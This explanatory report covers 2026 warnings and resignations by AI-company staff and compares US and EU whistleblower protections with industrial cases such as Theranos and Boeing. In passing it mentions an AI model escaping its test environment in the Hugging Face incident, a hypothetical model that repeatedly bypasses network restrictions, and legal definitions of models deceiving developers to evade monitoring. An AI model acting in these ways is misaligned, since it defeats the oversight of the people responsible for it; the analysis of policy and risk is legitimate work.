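On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists senior signatories including Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to build better ones, which could make progress too fast for people to supervise. The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate pause.

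Only 13 people had signed the right-to-warn letter two years before "Pacing the Frontier", six of them anonymously. Anthropic employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had little reason to fear retaliation, because their chief executive signed it too. But a letter that he would also sign was unlikely to accuse Anthropic of anything. "Pacing the Frontier" is good evidence that concern about the pace of development was widespread in the industry, but it does not report misconduct at any particular company.

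### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year, partly because of its reputation for safety, and stayed four months.

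He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he gave a different explanation for each company. He said employees at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

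Coxon wrote that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private.

In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, he called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot that had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he also told The Wall Street Journal that events could be out of control by the end of 2027 and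 that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere.

Coxon was well placed to see how quickly the companies were building models and how his colleagues talked about it. He worked on pretraining, so he was less able to judge the companies' safeguards, but his main accusation does not depend on any particular safeguard having failed. He argued that companies in a race will compromise on safety even if they mean well.

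### How people responded to Coxon

AP reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure is probably the number of views rather than the number of people who read the thread.

Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who led the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act on human goals and values), wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team and said he was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

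Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is probably the most useful in this exchange, because he was describing work that he led. He and Marks confirmed that people at AI companies have the fears Coxon described, but they did not endorse everything else in the thread. Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period, since "the next decade" runs to 2036 and Coxon was writing about the end of this decade.

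Many AI researchers outside these companies have given similar odds. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who became chief scientist at the UK government's AI safety institute, put the risk of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. These figures are opinions that differ by a factor of five or more, and there is no accepted way to calculate the risk.

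Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists at a briefing on another subject that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. But Pachocki had warned the day before that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily, The National reported.

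Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The White House does not appear to have responded to the posts. On the Friday before the posts, President Trump had deflected questions about AI safety and talked about beating China. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he preferred a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

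Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had expected this objection and wrote in his thread that the fears were "not a marketing stunt". Others argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing and could lead to rules that favor the largest companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and that centralized control of AI is the biggest danger.

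His conduct mostly supports him. He criticized both of his employers by name, and he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for building all-powerful machines might have helped them, but a ban on building more capable ones would not have. The argument about rules that favor large companies is harder to dismiss, because a pause could also protect today's leaders from new competitors.

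Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. When Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asked him about this in November, Coxon called them "blood money" and said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He told Reich he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. He also said he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have achieved more by staying and working on safety.

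### Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI

Coxon's thread encouraged people at OpenAI to speak up too. On September 10, Mikita Balesni, a researcher there, posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Jasmine Wang wrote about the danger of speeding toward AI that improves itself. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

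Three weeks later, OpenAI fired all three. It said on October 1 that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Some of the work in question involved an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models, and the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI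 risks* (2026).

The three wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and said its messages about their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak freely.

OpenAI responded on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was. It agreed that the whole industry needed to keep models open to monitoring, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

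OpenAI had also dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 over information he shared with outsiders, and in both cases the company kept the evidence private. The September posts alone are weak evidence of retaliation, because OpenAI had tolerated them for weeks. What Korbak and Balesni sent to outsiders matters much more. If Korbak gave METR information it needed for its investigation, his dismissal would discourage other employees from being candid with evaluators. If he or the others passed on unrelated secrets, most companies would have done the same. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules that applied to them to judge which happened.

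### David Robinson's comparison with nuclear power

David Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches and helped draft the framework it uses to judge dangerous capabilities. He resigned the same week as the dismissals, after three and a half years at the company. On October 3, The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He admitted that such resignations had become "something of a cliché".

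Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. The approach has advantages, because people use a product in ways testers do not anticipate, and a company can learn from small failures before its models become more dangerous. Robinson thought it depended on "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reported that he wrote "the time for trial and error is over" and recommended safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

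Those industries rely on several independent protections so that one person's mistake does not cause an accident. For AI tests, these might include a network with no route to the internet, a separate system that watches for attempts to get out, and a person with the authority to stop the test. Anthropic says a single misunderstanding left its test environment connected to the internet. Robinson's advice therefore addresses a real weakness, but he gave it in public only after the incidents had exposed that weakness, and he cited the Hugging Face attack as an example.

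He also asked for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching them. AI researchers do not yet understand how their models fail as well as nuclear engineers understand how reactors fail, so they could build several barriers and overlook the same flaw in each.

Robinson argued that people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", as quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. His own comparison suggests that the rules matter too, since a nuclear operator needs a license and a regulator can shut its plant down whatever the operator's culture. But such powers are not sufficient, since workers at Boeing's Renton factory skipped steps under the FAA's supervision.

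OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had just canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently ignored instructions, which gave the reply some support. But OpenAI took several of its recent precautions only after its models had misbehaved, which is roughly the approach Robinson was criticizing.

### A letter to former colleagues at Anthropic

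Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit in late August and explained why three months later in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He argues that Anthropic's good intentions have become part of the problem, because employees who believe their company is more responsible than its rivals can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead. He says they also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because the more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the harder it is for them to defend racing against it.

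He supported this with two decisions that outsiders can check. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development on its own under certain conditions. It had also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store customers' data. Zarkesh regarded both as concessions to competition. He also credited Anthropic with making sacrifices despite competitive pressure, including delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving many researchers to safety work.

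Zarkesh was more hopeful about cooperation than Coxon, partly because OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, and companies normally keep them private. If every company published them, each could see how fast the others were progressing, which would make an agreement to slow down easier to enforce. He acknowledged that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI might favor a measure that suits its position.

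### Which claims could someone check?

| Claim | Kind | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma: people at Anthropic face pressure to set aside what matters most | Culture | Interviews with staff, though he named no decision to ask about |
| Hitzig: OpenAI may already be sacrificing its principles to increase engagement | Conduct | The goals and measurements OpenAI uses when it adjusts ChatGPT |
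| Coxon: executives express fears in private that they soften in public | Conduct | Internal messages, or testimony from colleagues |
| Coxon: AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Only a catastrophe could confirm it, and a quiet 2027 would not refute a "could" |
| Robinson: OpenAI moves from launch to launch without enough care | Culture | The time and staff it gave to safety tests before each of the 12 launches |
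| Zarkesh: Anthropic weakened its safety commitments under competitive pressure | Conduct | The old and new policies show the changes; internal records might show the reasons |

The forecasts attracted far more attention than the claims about conduct, which is understandable because human extinction matters more than an advertising policy if there is any real chance of it. But a legislator who believed all of Coxon's thread would still not know which test to inspect or which document to request. Robinson could have helped, because the person in charge of 12 safety reports would know which tests a company ran before each launch and how long they took.

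Employees also make more specific complaints that receive less publicity. According to Landymore, Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, told colleagues in an internal message before he left that the company was turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects. An investigator could check this complaint by comparing the studies his team proposed with the ones OpenAI published.

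## Legal protection for employees of AI companies

Since January 2026, California has prohibited frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. A broader bill has been before Congress since May 2025 but has not passed. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2, 2026. These laws matter most to employees who, like Lochridge at OceanGate, can describe a danger but cannot name a rule the company has broken.

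### Which employees California's SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects only those employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

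Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that leads to injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Of the people who resigned with public warnings in 2026, Robinson and Sharma would almost certainly have qualified, because Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and Sharma led a safeguards team at Anthropic. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, and Zarkesh, who worked on research infrastructure, probably would not have. An engineer who spends one day a week fixing security flaws is arguably "addressing" risk, but she might not learn whether a judge agrees until after she has lost her job. The definition does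 not mention contractors or former employees.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protection of staff who qualify, but the criticism of how the law defines eligibility is sound, because employees anywhere in a company can find evidence of danger. Cheung, for example, was a laboratory technician at Theranos, and Pierson managed production at Boeing.

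The legislature did not explain in its SB 53 findings why it left out other staff. It favored "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its risks, and it warned that employees' reports may contain information that would threaten public safety if disclosed. A narrow definition fits both concerns, because people who assess risk are more likely to know whether an alarming test result is significant and are used to handling sensitive details. But protected reports go to officials and managers, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, so the need for secrecy is a weak reason to exclude everyone else.

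### What the employee must believe, and whom she can tell

To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules.

The definition of catastrophic risk sets a high bar. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

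- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes harms that reach people one at a time. Suppose a chatbot encourages 200 users to injure themselves, each in a separate conversation. An employee's warning about this would probably not meet the rule, even though the total is four times the threshold.

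Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. SB 53 was already in force, but whatever the reason for her dismissal, her concerns would be hard to fit into the law's definition of catastrophe.

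A report that the company has violated SB 53 does not have to meet this threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework promises a particular test before release and the company skips it, a covered employee can report the omission without claiming that it will cause deaths.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include the press or outside evaluators, so this part of SB 53 would not have covered Korbak's communications with METR. It also does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that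 office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public.

### An anonymous channel and a quick injunction

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response, so the channel has to let it reply to someone it cannot identify. AGORA's text also requires the company to share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

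Pierson had to write to Boeing's board himself. Under a rule like this, his warning would have reached the directors without a letter from him. But a company can release a model in less than a quarter, so a warning could reach the directors too late. The channel also stays inside the company, while the right-to-warn letter asked for one that extends outside it.

Developers may not use a contract or policy to prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue, under much the same test of proof that applies to aviation and pipeline workers.

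A judge can also grant a temporary injunction while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would deter colleagues from speaking up. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. For someone without a salary, an injunction may be worth more than damages years later. Lochridge's complaint spent ten months at OSHA without a decision. SB 53 lets the court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but sets no fixed sum or multiple of lost pay as damages.

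The public does not yet know how often employees have used these rights. Starting in 2027, the attorney general will publish annual summaries of their reports with identifying details removed.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs, when they make certain kinds of reports.

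An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 fits this definition well. An employee would not have to show that a theft had occurred.

An "AI violation" can be either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research group, considers the second definition the bill's most important feature because an employee could be protected without identifying any other law that her employer broke.

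The bill's wording still excludes a good deal. Coxon's warning that companies were racing toward superintelligence described a substantial danger, but an employer would say the danger was not specific. A log showing that a particular model had broken out of its test environment would support a much stronger claim. The bill also refers to a failure to respond, so an employer might argue that a worker who went to the government on the day she found the problem had not given the company time to respond. Her best answer would be that she reasonably believed the company was ignoring the danger, because the bill protects reasonable beliefs even if they are mistaken.

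An employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem. As under SB 53, a report to a newspaper would not be protected.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department under the aviation statute's procedures. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, the employer would have to reinstate her, pay double her lost wages with interest, and compensate her for other losses, including legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and spent 18 months without work would receive $900,000 in doubled wages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

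Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and the aviation procedures allow 90 days for that complaint. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year period for filing a claim, which could mislead her because that period applies to the lawsuit. Legal 500 also notes that the bill offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's program.

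### What happened in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, and 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley mainly argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from coming forward. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, according to the National Whistleblower Center.

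In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reported. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can block it, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill*, which covers a different bill. Grassley's bill was still pending on November 5. It is unclear who objected, or whether anyone had to do so on the Senate floor.

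There is no sign that the bill has moved since. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress was still negotiating the defense bill at the beginning of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add chip export restrictions to it. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and Grassley's would have to be reintroduced in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

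### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and appears to leave protection against retaliation to the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law. That statute is unusually helpful because it covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. In most cases, employees must first make a good-faith effort to tell their employer.

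Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who single out New York as the exception because it also protects reports of certain dangers. Illinois has protected reports of similar dangers since January 2025, under its amended Whistleblower Act. It is less certain whether the Illinois frontier law, SB 315, adds further protections. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists whistleblower protections among the features that a federal proposal shared with the three state frameworks, but identifies independent audits as the Illinois bill's main distinction.

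The federal proposal was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It contained whistleblower protections and could have overridden the three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They put the rules for the most powerful models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23.

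The FRONTIER Act would give the government powers it now lacks but does not appear to protect employees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers all nine sections and lists no ban on retaliation. The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

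SB 53's employee section might survive pre-emption, because a ban on firing whistleblowers is not obviously any of those three things. The general whistleblower statutes would probably survive, since the bill preserves generally applicable laws. SB 53's anonymous channel is more at risk, because a developer could argue that it is a form of incident reporting. Pre-emption of the transparency rules could also weaken the employee section indirectly, because an employee could no longer report a violation of those rules under SB 53 and would have to show a catastrophic danger.

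Trahan has since proposed a milder version. Her November 19 summary calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is still unclear whether SB 53's employee section would survive.

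### The European Union's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them follow-up questions through it. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches only since August 2, 2026, so people who used the tool in its first eight months could remain anonymous but had no specific legal protection.

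Each member state applies the directive through its own laws. It covers employees, former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. If an employer punishes one of them, the employer must prove it had another reason. The directive can also protect a worker who goes public, for instance when she has already reported the breach and the authorities have not acted in time, or when she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This protection for going public is closer to the right-to-warn letter's last principle than anything in SB 53 or Grassley's bill.

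The directive still requires a breach, but the AI Act makes one easier to find. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a duty broad enough that ignoring a serious danger may itself violate the Act. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models and seeking fines. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market.

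### An engineer with a worrying log

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco builds training software for a large frontier developer. She notices that an unreleased model has repeatedly bypassed its network restrictions while doing ordinary coding tasks. She believes customers' copies could break into hospital systems. She tells her manager, who thanks her and says the release will go ahead in three weeks. She is not on a safety team and knows of no broken rule.

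| Where she reports | Is she protected in December 2026? | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager or the company's hotline | Not under SB 53; under California's general statute only if she reasonably suspects a violation | Fix the model or delay its release |
| California's attorney general | The same | Sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| A member of Congress | The same | Ask questions and press for a hearing |
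| The EU's AI Office | Doubtful, because she works in California | Demand documents, test the model and seek its removal from the EU market |
| A newspaper | Generally no | Publish the story |

Her job is the first obstacle. SB 53 would protect a colleague on the safety team who read the same log and reported it to the attorney general, if he reasonably believed that the model might cause a catastrophe by attacking computers or evading control. She could show him the log and let him make the report, but the law would not protect her if the company punished her for starting the inquiry.

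Her other option is to report that the company broke a rule. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still applies alongside SB 53 and protects employees in any job who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. She can compare the company's conduct with its published framework, which SB 53 requires to describe how the company manages risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. If the framework promises an investigation whenever this happens and nobody has investigated, she can report a violation of SB 53 instead of a danger.

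This works only if the company has made a promise specific enough to violate. If a company writes only "we take appropriate steps", its employees have little to report. A company that weakens its framework, as Zarkesh accused Anthropic of doing with its safety commitments, also reduces what employees can report with protection. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks this way if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

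Even a protected report might not stop the model's release. The attorney general could investigate, sue, and pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives none of them the power to test the model or hold it back. If the model escaped after its release, the company might not have to report it, because under SB 53 a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not require death or injury.

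Her protection would depend on where she worked. If she worked in the developer's New York office, she could rely on section 740 without identifying a violation. In the Dublin office, Irish law would protect a report to the AI Office if she reasonably believed that the company was neglecting a systemic risk. From San Francisco, she could still use the AI Office's tool, but her main protection would be its anonymity. The AI Office might also have trouble acting before the release, because most of the AI Act's duties concern models that companies place on the EU market.

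Grassley's bill would protect an engineer in San Francisco who told Congress or a federal agency about a specific danger, with a log to support her warning, when her manager was going ahead with a release anyway. But the agency still could not stop the release. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. That act alone, however, would give the engineer no new protection for reporting the danger.

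## How the warnings and their reception compare

In the table below, the time to official action runs from the first external warning, and the time to failure runs from the first internal warning.

| Case | First internal warning | First external warning | Recipient and its powers | Time to official action | Time to the failure | What happened to the employee | Did the failure match the warning? |
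|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | April 11, 2014 | March 2014 | New York State, which forwarded the complaint to CMS; CMS could inspect and revoke the certificate | 18 months to an inspection, 28 to sanctions | Patients were already getting unreliable results | Shultz resigned and Cheung left; company lawyers later threatened both | Yes |
| Boeing | June 9, 2018 | June 2019 | NTSB, with a limited role in the crash inquiries; later the FAA, which could suspend Boeing's certificates | Under 6 months to the FAA's promise to investigate | 5 months to the first crash, 9 to the second, 5½ years to the door plug | Pierson retired and alleged no retaliation | Crashes: mostly no; door plug: partly |
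| BP | Early 2003, about the corrosion group | Early 2003 | An outside contact whom BP did not name; powers unknown | No action before the spill; a federal order 13 days after it | 3 years | BP's lawyers found intimidation in the group | Partly: staff criticized the monitoring, not the lines that leaked |
| OceanGate | January 18, 2018, in writing | February 6, 2018 | OSHA, which could order reinstatement but not stop the dives | None on safety; OSHA closed the case after 310 days | 5 years and 5 months | OceanGate fired Lochridge the next day, then sued him | Closely, though in a later hull |
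| OpenAI's exit agreements | Spring 2024 | May 2024 | The press, with no legal powers; from July 2024 the SEC, which could investigate | No known SEC action; OpenAI reversed itself in 6 days | No accident; the contracts were the problem | OpenAI threatened employees' equity | OpenAI's documents confirmed it |
| Saunders's testimony | Not known | September 17, 2024 | A Senate subcommittee, which could hold hearings and propose laws | None known | 22 months to the Hugging Face breach | He had already left OpenAI | Partly: he foresaw AI cyberattacks, not an escape from a test |
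| Coxon's resignation | Not known | September 8, 2026 | The public | None known | No failure so far | He gave up unvested shares | Too early to tell |

In the four industrial cases, no government body acted on an employee's warning before the harm began. But only two of the warnings reached an agency in time for it to act. New York and CMS had Shultz's complaint in the spring of 2014, and OSHA had Lochridge's in February 2018. Pierson approached no agency until both aircraft had crashed, and there is no sign that the complaints about BP's corrosion group reached a regulator before the spill.

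CMS inspectors arrived at Theranos 18 months after the first complaint. At that pace, an agency that received Pierson's email on the day he wrote it would have reached Renton in December 2019, after both crashes. An agency that received Lochridge's complaint would have reached OceanGate in August 2019, almost four years before the implosion. OceanGate is therefore the clearest missed opportunity of the four, since even a slow regulator would have had time to act.

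### Why did some warnings lead to action?

Specific evidence helped Shultz. He described a particular way of handling proficiency samples, so the New York official who read his email could tell him that it would violate state and federal requirements. Pierson told the FAA that a whole factory was under too much pressure, and nearly three months later the agency had not interviewed him. Lochridge's inspection report was the most specific evidence of all, but it achieved nothing, perhaps because the details never reached anyone who could act on them.

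The recipient's power to inspect explains somewhat more. CMS could enter Theranos's laboratory, read its quality-control records and revoke its certificate, and it did all three. OSHA's whistleblower investigator had no authority over a submersible. Boeing is the main case against this explanation, because the FAA had ample power over the Renton factory but promised to interview Pierson only when members of Congress pressed it at a public hearing. CMS could also have inspected Theranos when New York forwarded the complaint in April 2014, but there is no sign that it did so until the following year.

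Theranos also supports the idea that a warning must cite a broken rule to have an effect. Shultz could cite a rule on proficiency testing, while Lochridge had no standard for carbon-fiber hulls to cite and BP's transit lines were exempt from the federal pipeline rules. Regulators considered Shultz's complaint because of that rule, but CMS eventually sanctioned Theranos under other rules. OpenAI is a better counterexample, because it abandoned its non-disparagement clauses within days even though no agency or court had found them unlawful.

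Rules also affect which warnings employees give. California's general statute protects only reports of violations, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies this as the statute's most important gap. An employee with a lawyer will therefore look for a violation to report, even if something else worries her more.

The best single example in favor of publicity is OpenAI, which had left its exit papers alone for years but reversed course within days of Vox's first article. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that publicity works on AI companies partly because they fear their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. This is plausible for companies that compete for a small number of researchers, but Boeing's mechanics had much less of this power over their employer.

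Coxon's resignation suggests that publicity may not be enough to make governments act. His posts reached a vast audience, but no government is known to have taken any binding step because of them. The resignation didn't prompt Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause AI development, which he and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Publicity also wasn't necessary for regulators to act at Theranos, where the inspectors arrived before the first critical article.

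The complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC in July 2024 fits poorly with all four explanations. The whistleblowers had the contracts, a federal rule that the contracts might break, an agency able to investigate, and wide press coverage. Yet according to AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The agency may have investigated in private, or decided the matter was no longer urgent because OpenAI had already changed its contracts.

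The cost of the remedy may matter as much as any of this. Removing a clause from its exit papers cost OpenAI very little, whereas Campbell would have had to stop a production line with 38 unfinished aircraft parked outside. But BP doesn't fit this explanation, since it said the smart pig runs it skipped were not especially expensive.

These cases are too few to separate the explanations properly, and several factors occurred together at Theranos. Publicity seems to work well when a company can fix the problem cheaply on its own. When the fix is expensive or the company denies the problem, someone needs the power to inspect, and a broken rule gives that person a reason to use it.

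### The case for comparing AI employees with industrial whistleblowers

Employees of AI companies, like those in the industrial cases, know things that outsiders cannot easily find out. AIWI collected 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously, mostly to journalists, between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, from April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They also said it had run tests on earlier versions of the models rather than the versions it released.

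This resembles the complaint about Theranos, which ran its proficiency samples on one kind of machine and patients' blood on another. In both cases, a good test result may reveal little about the product people use, and only an insider would know that it differs from the one tested. The OpenAI practice is not necessarily as bad, because an earlier version of a model may be similar enough for some tests to be informative. AIWI did not ask the companies to respond to any of these accounts.

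Boeing and the AI companies also faced similar commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and American companies could fall behind competitive Chinese models if they slowed down. Two people told the newspaper that the companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. Boeing had no comparable excuse in 2018, since it could have stopped its production line without consulting Airbus.

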